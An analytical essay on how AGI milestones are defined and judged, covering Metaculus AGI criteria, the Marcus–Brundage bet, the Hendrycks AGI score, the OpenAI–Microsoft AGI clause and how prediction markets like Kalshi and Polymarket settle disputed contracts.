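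Some people thought the delay absurd even before Astra. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a 2025 essay, argues that the question seemed "resolved in spirit" from 2020, when GPT-3 and the Atari-playing program Agent57 both appeared. The "unified" clause, however, is meant to exclude such pairs, since GPT-3 couldn't play the games and Agent57 couldn't hold a conversation. On Manifold, a play-money prediction site, one trader in the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* explained a bet on No by citing the "Montezuma's revenge" and "unified system" requirements. But that market's rules relied on agreement among industry experts, so the trader may have been betting on the wrong criteria.

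### The stricter question

Metaculus has a second question, about the first "general" AI system without the "weakly". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* quotes its criteria. They keep the idea of a unified system but change all four tests:

| Weak question | Stricter question |
|---|---|
| Turing test of Loebner Silver type | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
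| Winograd schemas at 90% | A question-and-answer benchmark, with a 90% average and at least 75% in every subject |
| SAT mathematics at the 75th percentile | 90% of interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark, on the first answer |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours | Assembly of a 1:8 scale model Ferrari, from instructions that a person could read |

In the adversarial Turing test, judges ask questions designed to favour the humans and identify the machine. Tasks in the weak question have to be easy for a typical graduate, but this question only requires that some humans can do each of its four tasks, and few people could do them all.

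The model car test is the most contentious addition. An AI system could do every office job and still fail because it lacked suitable robot hands. That result makes sense if AGI includes physical work, but it is strange if the definition is meant to measure thinking. The criteria reduce the problem slightly by letting someone equip the system with "appropriate actuators".

The requirement to score at least 75% in every subject may be harder to meet than the required 90% average. The benchmark, MMLU, covers 57 subjects, and some of its answer keys are wrong. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and elsewhere rechecked samples of it in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system that answered correctly where the key is wrong would lose marks, and might not reach 75% in virology unless it had learned the mistakes. Errors are far rarer in most other subjects,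 so they affect the average much less.

The stricter question can also resolve Yes too easily. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* stood at 76% for Yes, although only seven people had traded on it. Its author worried that a rigid model that couldn't develop any truly new ability could still pass all four tests. This worry and the one about robot hands can both be right, because the same list can exclude some systems that deserve to be called AGI and admit others that don't.

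### Why a list is harder than its items

Suppose a list has $n$ tests and a system passes test $i$ by the deadline with probability $p_i$. If the results are independent, the chance that it passes all of them is

$$P(\text{all}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a forecaster gives each of four independent tests a 90% chance of being passed, the chance that all four are passed is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$, or about two in three. If each test has an even chance, the chance of passing all four is about 6%.

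A rule that allows some failures is more forgiving. If a system has the same probability $p$ of passing each of ten tests, the chance of at least eight passes is

$$P(\text{at least 8}) = \sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

At 70% each, the three terms are 23.3%, 12.1% and 2.8%, which add up to about 38%.

AI abilities are correlated, though. A better model tends to be better at many things at once, and a slowdown in research would delay progress on all of them. In the extreme case, a system passes either every test or none, so the chance of meeting the definition equals the chance of passing any one test, no matter how many the definition requires.

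| Rule | Chance for each test | Independent tests | Perfectly correlated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4 | 90% | 66% | 90% |
| All 4 | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 70% | 38% | 70% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 90% | 93% | 90% |

The last row shows the opposite effect. When each test is very likely to be passed, independence raises the chance of meeting the definition, because the failures are spread out and the rule allows two of them.

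In reality, results on the tests are partly correlated. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of the ten tests has a 95% chance of being passed if it is fast and a 45% chance if it is slow. Each test then has a 70% chance overall. But the chance of passing at least eight is 99% in the fast case and 3% in the slow one, which averages to 51%.

The abilities listed in the weak Metaculus question are probably highly correlated, since a model that can play *Montezuma's Revenge* can almost certainly do SAT mathematics. Demonstrations of those abilities are much less correlated, because a hobbyist who spends a weekend on an Atari game has no reason to recruit judges for a Turing test as well. A forecaster has to consider both correlations, and the difference between them helps explain how a list can remain formally unmet after the abilities exist.

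### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose a list of ten. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out the terms on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of these tasks by the end of 2027:

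1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow its twists, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read new novels and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
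5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same condition.
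10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

The bet excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that its outcome does not depend on progress in robot hardware. More than one system may do the tasks, but not ten completely separate systems.

If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Let $p$ be the probability that Brundage wins. He breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

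$$2{,}000\,p = 20{,}000\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{20{,}000}{22{,}000} = \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

Both men have also pledged to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so the bet decides who chooses the charities. This doesn't change the answer as long as Brundage values a dollar to Marcus's charity less than a dollar to his own, because the same discount applies to both the $2,000 and the $20,000 and cancels out.

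If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely, Brundage would need each one to have about an 89% chance. That is a lot to ask of a list that includes a Nobel-calibre discovery. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage 17% in January 2025, though from only 54 forecasters. At that probability his expected loss was about $16,000. Related questions on the same page gave 99% to the task about novels and 90% to the one about proofs, both by 2030. Those later deadlines explain part of the contrast, but the hardest items on the list probably explain more. (Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's own probability from the odds. He only had to think Brundage's chance was below 91%.)

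The tasks also vary widely in difficulty. Three of them require work at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, and Brundage needs at least one of these because the others only get him to seven. If those seven are certain and each of the three has an independent chance $q$ of success, then $1-(1-q)^3$ must reach 10/11, so $q$ has to be about 55%.

The two men choose the judges by mutual agreement, and the judges have broad discretion and may take months to decide. They must decide whether a task could be done with modest resources, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has done it. This avoids the problem with the Metaculus question, where an ability may not count until somebody demonstrates it, but it requires the judges to estimate what an untried system could do.

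### How the ten tasks stood in late 2026

The proof task looks closest to being settled. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society describes how a more capable internal model found the proof and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Marcus and Brundage later softened this task. It now covers only proofs that build on results already in formal libraries, or within a limited amount of extra reading, but the AI has to succeed on 20 papers out of 20. Because the chances multiply, as they do across a list of tests, a system that converts 95% of papers correctly has only a 36% chance of converting all 20, and one that converts 99% correctly has an 82% chance.

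New games are nearly as promising. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, but only 62.7% with a different harness. The *Portal* run is weaker evidence, because that game is old and players have published its solutions. Two months before Astra, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI models struggled to improve at a complex board game by playing it repeatedly. "Almost any new video game" covers long strategy games as well as short puzzles, so the result could depend heavily on which games the judges choose.

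The coding test is hard to pass because it requires an AI to write "bug-free" code "reliably". Astra solved 57.9% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Those tasks are not 10,000-line programs, but that success rate is well below what most people would call reliable. Human programmers also rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug, so the judges may have to choose between applying the wording literally and accepting the standard expected of professional programmers.

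Current models have, at least in part, the abilities needed for the tasks about films, novels, obituaries and legal briefs, but it remains uncertain how many mistakes the judges will allow. One judge might accept a single invented case in a hundred briefs, while another might consider it disqualifying.

If Brundage gets all seven of these, the bet depends on the three hardest tasks. His best argument may be the Navier–Stokes proof, which addresses a problem that had defeated mathematicians for generations. But mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and the judges would have to decide whether a proof is a "scientific discovery", whether it shifted a paradigm or only answered a question, and how much people had helped. Even much narrower wording can be hard to judge. *hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) describes its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into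 a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the author had decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous.

Pulitzer- or Oscar-calibre writing is even harder to judge, because no test exists for either and the real prizes depend on juries and voters whose choices people dispute every year.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the ten tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. This seems right about the three prize-level tasks, which hardly any human can do. The objection matters less for the bet itself, because Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight passes would be "strong evidence" of generality, which makes the list a sufficient condition, or nearly so. They did not agree that a system needs eight passes to be AGI. Marcus cited the ten tasks in September 2026 when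 he disputed a declaration that AGI had arrived, but failing them doesn't show that a system is not AGI.

### A percentage instead of a pass

Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), a paper with about 30 authors that takes a rival approach, replacing pass or fail with a score. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100% means AGI. Dan Hendrycks also led the work on MMLU and APPS, the two benchmarks in the stricter Metaculus question.

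| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided further. General knowledge, for instance, covers common sense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2 points each. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or limbs. They also leave out specialised economic know-how and the combined expertise of all educated people. A system could therefore score 100% without being able to build the model Ferrari or make a Nobel-calibre discovery.

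GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. A pass-or-fail list requiring both would have recorded only that it failed.

The equal weights are open to an obvious objection. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them to reward breadth, but the psychological theory doesn't require them. Someone who thinks an assistant is barely intelligent if it can't remember the previous week might give memory storage half the total weight and divide the rest equally among the other nine abilities. GPT-5's score would then fall to about 32%. Leaving out speed and hearing and weighting the other eight abilities equally would instead raise the original score to 60%.

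Whatever the weights, a weighted average reaches 100% only when every ability does, so two people who disagree about the weights would still agree on whether a system had reached AGI under this definition. The weights matter a great deal at lower thresholds. A forecasting question with a 90% threshold could resolve Yes for a system with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory storage.

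*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes issue with the averaging itself, which lets strength in one area make up for failure in another. One simple alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_{10})^{1/10}$$

Because GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, its geometric mean is 0. That reflects the idea that a general mind can't lack a basic faculty, but it also makes the result so sensitive that a forecast could depend on whether a model remembered one short story, which an adjudicator would not want. If GPT-5 had earned 1 point out of 10 for storage, its ordinary average would have risen from 57% to 58%, while its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to 49%.

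Forecasters also face a more practical difficulty, because the definition doesn't fix one way to compute the score. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a set of tasks that anyone can assess by hand, supplemented by the best tests available at the time. This keeps the definition from going out of date as quickly as a fixed benchmark, but it means two careful assessors can reach different totals. The published figure for GPT-5 also varies, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* gives it as 58%. A forecasting question that uses the score needs to name an assessor, a date and a harness. The harness matters most for memory, because a model that keeps notes in a file may or may not count as storing new memories.

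In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, with none for that year's models. Memory is probably still the 2026 models' weakest area. Forrester calls Astra an AGI, but notes that what Astra learned while playing ARC-AGI-3 "dies with the run".

A score of 100% may also require more than the definition does. The sample questions include the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Plenty of well-educated adults know one of these, but few know all three, and fewer still also know calculus and musical rhythm. Hendrycks and colleagues chose abilities that educated people frequently have, but if an educated adult had a 95% chance of passing each of 50 independent tests of such abilities, only about 8% of educated adults would pass them all.

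## Who decides that a milestone has been reached

The person or company that applies a definition of AGI often has something to gain from the answer. OpenAI and Microsoft wrote AGI into a contract and spent almost seven years changing its terms, including who could decide that AGI had been achieved. Prediction markets also have to appoint adjudicators, and in February 2026 two markets paid out differently on the same Super Bowl halftime show.

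### The AGI clause

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI planned to earn money by licensing what it called "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Under a clause in their agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the terms changed.

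The public definition came from OpenAI's Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This wording suits a mission statement better than a contract, because "most" could refer to jobs, tasks or wages, and the Charter doesn't say whether physical work counts. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which may have given it leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

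In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported on a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the agreement, OpenAI would be considered to have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this threshold as an addition to the older requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

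Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, since a brilliant system that OpenAI sold at cost would fail the test. But the threshold dealt with Microsoft's worry, because Microsoft could lose its rights only once OpenAI was able to pay the early investors in full. The threshold was also less objective than it looks, because the agreement reportedly required only the *ability* to generate the profits. OpenAI could have argued, years before earning them, that a new model had this ability. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

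In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Their new agreement also made less depend on the declaration, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 even if AGI came sooner. A verified declaration would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. It would also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last through 2030.

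The panel could stop a premature declaration, but the announced terms gave it no power to act if OpenAI made no declaration. Guarding against early declarations rather than late ones was probably right, since OpenAI would save money by declaring AGI early. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give the definition they would use. One provision avoided the problem of definition by setting limits on computing power, which is much easier to check than general intelligence. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to these "compute thresholds".

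In April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause no longer has any effect. This seems right, because none of the announced terms depends on a declaration of AGI.

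| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decided | What AGI would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Charter's definition, as far as the public knew | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023, as reported | Outperforming humans at most valuable work, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | OpenAI | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | A definition in the contract, which the companies did not announce | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue-share payments, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
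| April 2026 | None announced | Nobody | Nothing announced |

The companies ended the argument over AGI by using a date and a sum of money instead. They could do this because each needed to know only how much it would pay or receive. A forecaster who wants to know when AGI will arrive can't do the same.

### Huang's declaration under three sets of rules

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on X that AGI had been reached with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) quotes the phrase that most people remember. According to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), it was his third such declaration.

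In March, Huang had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but his September post did not mention this test. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could create one in theory, but he considered the question hypothetical until a person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, does so. Anyone who turned Huang's test into a forecasting question would need to choose between these two very different achievements and specify whether $1 billion means annual sales or a valuation, which a single optimistic investor can set.

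Gary Marcus replied by asking whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He clearly did, since Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and Huang's post mentioned 100,000 of them. A cryptocurrency executive had called Huang the "most credible referee". The incentive doesn't make the declaration false, but it makes it weaker evidence, because Huang had a reason to say the same thing either way. (If he hoped to lift Nvidia's share price, it didn't work. The shares fell 2% on the next trading day.)

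A forecasting platform can avoid judging whether Huang was right by asking only who said what. Polymarket asks whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. Huang does not speak for OpenAI, so his post cannot resolve the question to Yes.

Kalshi's question covers any company. Its rules appear in *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a page from Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that offers the market. A company must officially announce that "it has achieved" AGI, using the word "achieved", "attained", "reached" or "developed". Calling a system "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" is not enough. Huang's post probably fails because he credited another company's model and because "AGI has arrived" uses none of the four verbs.

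His March statement, "We've achieved AGI", came closer. It used the right verb, and Nvidia is a company, but "we" could have meant Nvidia, the industry or humanity. If the market was already open in March, Kalshi did not treat the remark as an official announcement by Nvidia, because the market was still trading in June.

Kalshi's rule has a larger gap. It accepts an announcement from any company that verifiably exists and whose business at least two of the listed news organisations have covered. A start-up profiled by two of them could therefore resolve the market Yes with a press release, and Kalshi would not have to check the software. In June 2026 the market gave a 64% chance of a qualifying announcement before 2029, 71% before 2030 and 73% before 2031. These are forecasts of what companies will say, and they depend on which companies count. In October 2025 the page for Anthony's question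 about weakly general AI showed a related Metaculus forecast of only a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim to have developed AGI that year.

Anthony's own question requires a demonstration that the system can pass the four tests or a credible statement from its developers, so the word "AGI" is not enough. Huang did not demonstrate that Astra could pass the tests, and he is not one of its developers. The table applies the three sets of rules to his post and to some invented statements.

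| Statement | Polymarket | Kalshi | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang says that AGI has arrived with Astra | No | Probably not | No |
| Nvidia officially announces, "Nvidia has achieved AGI" | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI officially announces, "OpenAI has achieved AGI" | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI credibly states that Astra can pass the four tests | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI could therefore cause the two markets to resolve Yes without affecting the Metaculus question, or cause the Metaculus question to resolve Yes without affecting the markets, depending on how it described the same model. It is unclear whether Polymarket or Kalshi formally ruled on Huang's post, and the Metaculus question appears to still be open.

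### How Kalshi settles a dispute

Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), writes its own contracts and decides how they resolve. The procedure below combines Kalshi's help page *Market Outcomes* with the January 2025 rulebook.

1. When a contract expires, Kalshi compares its terms with information from the source named in the contract. This takes between one hour and more than twelve.
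2. Before paying anyone, Kalshi may open a formal review. Only Kalshi can decide to do this, and it must announce the review on its website.
3. An Outcome Review Committee examines the evidence and rules within 24 hours. Its decision is final.
4. If nobody can determine whether the event met the terms, Kalshi may pay both sides according to the last traded price. If no price is available, or Kalshi considers it unfair, the committee decides how to divide the money.

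Traders have little say in how Kalshi settles a contract. They can submit a "Request to Settle", but Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, described it as only a suggestion and found no independent appeal process. The rulebook also lets Kalshi replace a contract's source after trading has begun, as long as the new source is objective and verifiable. With a similar power, Tradesports could have settled its North Korean missile contract using a different source.

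Kalshi also revises its rulebook after disputes. In February 2026 it halted a market about Iran with about $21.7 million in trading volume and settled it at the last price before a person's death, citing an exception already in that market's rules. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that the company then moved to add the same rule to its general rulebook. If the exception did cover the Iran case, Kalshi did not change that market's terms after the fact, but traders who had read only the general rules could easily have been surprised.

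### How Polymarket settles a dispute

Polymarket's international site lets outsiders propose and challenge outcomes. It uses a system called UMA, in which people who hold UMA's digital tokens have the final vote. (On Polymarket's separate US exchange, according to Shepstone, the company's own staff decide.) Polymarket sets out these steps:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by depositing a bond, typically $750.
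2. Anyone else then has two hours to challenge it by depositing an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal becomes the official result.
3. A first challenge leads to a new proposal, with another two hours in which to challenge it.
4. A second challenge opens a debate of 24 to 48 hours on Discord, a chat service, where both sides can post evidence.
5. UMA's token holders vote for about 48 hours. A disputed market takes four to six days in all.

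Polymarket's *Resolution*, an earlier version of the same guide, explains what happens to the bonds. The winner of a vote gets back the $750 and half of the loser's bond, for a gain of $375. The loser forfeits $750. Let $p$ be the chance that the challenger wins, and let $S$ be the extra money the challenger would receive on tokens they already hold if the ruling changed. A challenge that goes to a vote is worth making when

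$$p\,(375+S) > 750\,(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{750}{1{,}125+S}$$

For a challenge to be worthwhile, someone with no position in the market needs a better than two-in-three chance of winning it. A trader with $20 at stake needs about a 66% chance and would have to risk more than 37 times that amount, while one with $1,000 at stake needs only a 35% chance. The bonds discourage frivolous challenges, but they also leave most of the policing to people with large positions.

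UMA's voters have a financial reason to agree with one another, because they stake tokens and can lose some of them by voting with the minority. Votes stay secret until everyone has committed to one, so nobody can copy the leading answer. In theory, honest voters will expect others to report the truth, which makes the truth the safest vote. This works well when the evidence is clear, but on a question such as whether an AI system counts as AGI, voters have to predict which reading will be popular, even if they think another is better.

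Polymarket can also influence the result by publishing "additional context" that voters should consider when something unexpected happens, although this context is not allowed to change the question's fundamental intent. Shepstone cites an analysis that found UMA voters had never overturned one of these clarifications. If that is right, Polymarket can effectively decide any dispute it chooses to comment on.

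### How Metaculus settles a dispute

Metaculus has no bonds because its forecasters do not trade against one another for money. Its staff usually resolve the questions, and forecasters who disagree can make their case in the comments. Staff can annul a question or correct a wrong resolution, which is much harder for an exchange to do once it has paid people.

The weak-AGI question instead leaves disputes to its author and two AI experts, whom he chooses "in good faith", as Our World in Data records. The author needs only one of them to agree. If each expert independently agrees with the author with probability $a$, the author's view prevails with probability

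$$1-(1-a)^2$$

The author's opinion prevails 75% of the time if each expert independently has a 50% chance of agreeing, and 91% of the time if that chance is 70%. The vote is therefore more like a ruling by the author that is overturned only if both experts disagree. This may be reasonable, since the author knows what they meant by the question. But the question could stay open until 2200, and the procedure does not specify who votes if the author has died.

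### Cardi B at the Super Bowl

Both platforms used these procedures for contracts on who would perform in the 2026 Super Bowl halftime show, a much simpler question than AGI. Cardi B appeared briefly during Bad Bunny's set, dancing and mouthing the lyrics. The law firm Steptoe reports that she had no microphone, did not audibly sing and did not play an instrument.

Kalshi's rules excluded "dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", so the result depended on whether she had been singing. If mouthing the words did not count as singing, the answer was No. But someone singing without a microphone in a stadium would look much the same on television. Kalshi decided it could not determine the outcome and applied its last-price rule, which set the split at 26 and 74 cents. Polymarket, whose rules relied partly on a "consensus of credible reporting", resolved its contract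 Yes. Shepstone notes that most major outlets said she had performed.

| Holding | Kalshi paid | Polymarket paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Yes contracts | $260 | $1,000 |
| 1,000 No contracts | $740 | $0 |

Traders had exchanged more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's halftime market and more than $10 million on Polymarket's, though Kalshi's figure covers every possible performer, not only Cardi B. One trader who had bet on Yes complained to the CFTC that Kalshi's settlement broke the law and asked for about $3,700, the amount someone with 5,000 Yes contracts would have lost by receiving 26 cents for each instead of a dollar.

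The split could be expensive for a trader who had treated the two contracts as the same bet. Suppose a trader paid $950 for 1,000 Yes contracts on Kalshi at 30 cents each and 1,000 No contracts on Polymarket at 65 cents each, expecting to collect $1,000 whatever Cardi B did. The trader would have received only $260, all of it from Kalshi. A trader who held the opposite pair would have collected $1,740.

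Both rulings are defensible because the two sets of rules asked for different evidence. Kalshi's required a fact about Cardi B's voice, while Polymarket's allowed a ruling based on how journalists described the show. The best argument for Kalshi's settlement is that the company did not claim to know something it couldn't find out. But once people are arguing about the rules, the price is largely a forecast of how Kalshi will rule, so paying the last price means paying out a forecast of a ruling that Kalshi never makes. It also gives traders a reason to push up the price just before trading stops, since each extra cent would be worth $100 to someone with 10,000 Yes contracts. Kalshi's rulebook reduces this risk by banning manipulation and letting the company reject an unfair price.

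The same rule could apply to AGI. If a company's announcement were so badly worded that Kalshi could not decide whether it qualified, holders of Yes contracts might receive the last price, say 73 cents on the dollar. They would get most of the full payout without anyone having decided whether the company had announced AGI, let alone built it.

### How often rulings are wrong

Famous disputes make it hard to tell how common mistakes are. The clearest measurement comes from Bosse and colleagues, who also used AI agents to resolve their 1,499 generated questions. Three copies of an agent running Google's Gemini 3 Pro researched each answer. They disagreed on 131 questions, which an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then decided.

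Compared with the human expert's rulings on the random sample of 100, the AI system had made four mistakes. It had resolved one question Yes that should have been No, one No that should have been Yes, and two that should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate the error rate by starting from the assumption that every rate is equally likely, which after $k$ errors in $n$ questions gives an average estimate of

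$$\frac{k+1}{n+2} = \frac{4+1}{100+2} \approx 4.9\%$$

with a plausible range from 1.6% to 9.8%. That is a good result, since answering No every time would have been wrong on about 30% of the questions. It is also much cheaper than relying on people. The expert took an average of 13 minutes per question, so checking all 1,499 by hand would have taken about 325 hours.

The agents were worst at recognising that a question had no valid answer. The AI system caught only one of the three questions that the expert annulled, and the Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. This is worrying for milestone questions, because an agent could find a headline like "AGI has arrived" and resolve a question Yes when the criteria required something else.

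Bosse and colleagues also asked expert forecasters to rate 149 of the questions before they resolved. The experts accepted 112 (the paper prints 122, but its percentages imply 112) and rejected 25 as trivial or uninteresting. They considered the other 12 (8%) ambiguous or otherwise flawed, which is about twice the estimated annulment rate of 4%. The two samples were different and small, so the gap may be due to chance, but it makes sense that flawed questions often resolve without trouble. For example, two electric-flight questions with different rules about stopping would resolve the same way if no plane took off.

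According to Shepstone, about 98.5% of Polymarket's markets resolve without a vote by UMA's token holders, so at most about 1.5% go to a vote. That share measures serious disputes and is not directly comparable with the 4.9% error rate, because some votes may confirm a correct proposal and some wrong proposals may pass when nobody challenges them within two hours.

Clear criteria do not prevent mistakes either. In January 2026 Kalshi wrongly settled several markets on how many games American football teams would win. The San Francisco 49ers had won 12 games, but people who had bet on more than 10.5 got back only what they had paid. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* reports that a post about the mistake drew more than a million views before Kalshi paid the winners in full. Kalshi acknowledged in an email to them that it had determined the market "in error". Nobody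 disputed the 49ers' record or the meaning of the rule, but the winners still needed a way to get the mistake corrected, and publicity seems to have provided it.

### Rules, judgment and what the adjudicator stands to gain

A strict rule protects traders from an adjudicator's opinions, but it can also give an answer that seems absurd. In January 2026 a US military operation captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Polymarket had a market on whether the United States would invade the country, with more than $10.5 million in trading volume. Many traders expected it to resolve Yes, but Shepstone reports that it resolved No because the rules required an operation "intended to establish control" over territory. Polymarket's ruling was reasonable on the text, but someone still had to judge what the US government intended.

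Announcement rules for AGI remove most of that judgment. Almost anyone can check whether OpenAI has published a particular sentence. The price is that a company with an interest in the subject decides when to publish it. Let $E$ be the arrival of AGI in the sense a forecaster cares about, and $Y$ a qualifying announcement. Then

$$P(Y) = P(Y\mid E)\,P(E) + P(Y\mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

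Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the deadline, and that a company would announce it with 80% probability if it had arrived and 30% if it had not. A market that resolves on the announcement should then be priced at 55%, and a Yes would imply a 73% chance that AGI had arrived. If announcing became more attractive and the two probabilities rose to 90% and 60%, the price should rise to 75% with no change in the technology. A Yes would then be weaker evidence, implying only a 60% chance that AGI had arrived.

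Contracts can change whether a company has a reason to declare a milestone. Until April 2026, OpenAI could hope that a verified declaration of AGI would end its payments to Microsoft. The new agreement removed that reason to declare AGI, along with a reason for Microsoft to object if OpenAI did. Traders in markets that resolve on an announcement therefore needed to follow the companies' negotiations as well as their models. The people who know most about a coming announcement cannot legally trade on it at Kalshi, whose rules bar anyone with material inside information or any influence over the outcome.

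Platforms have interests too. In a complaint against Kalshi, the attorney general of Massachusetts objected that the company both writes the contract and determines "the basis for settlement". Kalshi doesn't bet against its customers as a casino does, so it has no obvious reason to favour Yes or No, but it does have a reason to avoid angering either side of a large market. A split payment may look like the safest way to do that, though it angered people anyway in the Cardi B case.

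UMA's voters can have a direct interest in the outcome, because token holders may also have bet on the market. Miller (2026) reports in *Understanding the Financial Dynamics of Polymarket's Dispute Resolution* that almost 20% of the people judging disputes have financial ties to the outcomes. Votes are weighted by tokens, so the size of those people's holdings matters more than their number. In March 2025, one holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, an estimated 25% of the vote, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. Someone with a quarter of the votes needs only a third of the rest to win. The market resolved Yes although nobody had confirmed a deal. Polymarket called the situation "unprecedented" but gave no refunds.

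Shepstone estimates that in early 2026 half of all UMA tokens cost about $22 million, while Polymarket held about $330 million of users' money. Buying that many tokens would raise their price, but an attacker would need only a majority of the tokens used in the vote. UMA's system is least reliable when a market is large and its wording is vague, because an attacker then has the most to gain and can most easily present a false answer as an honest reading.

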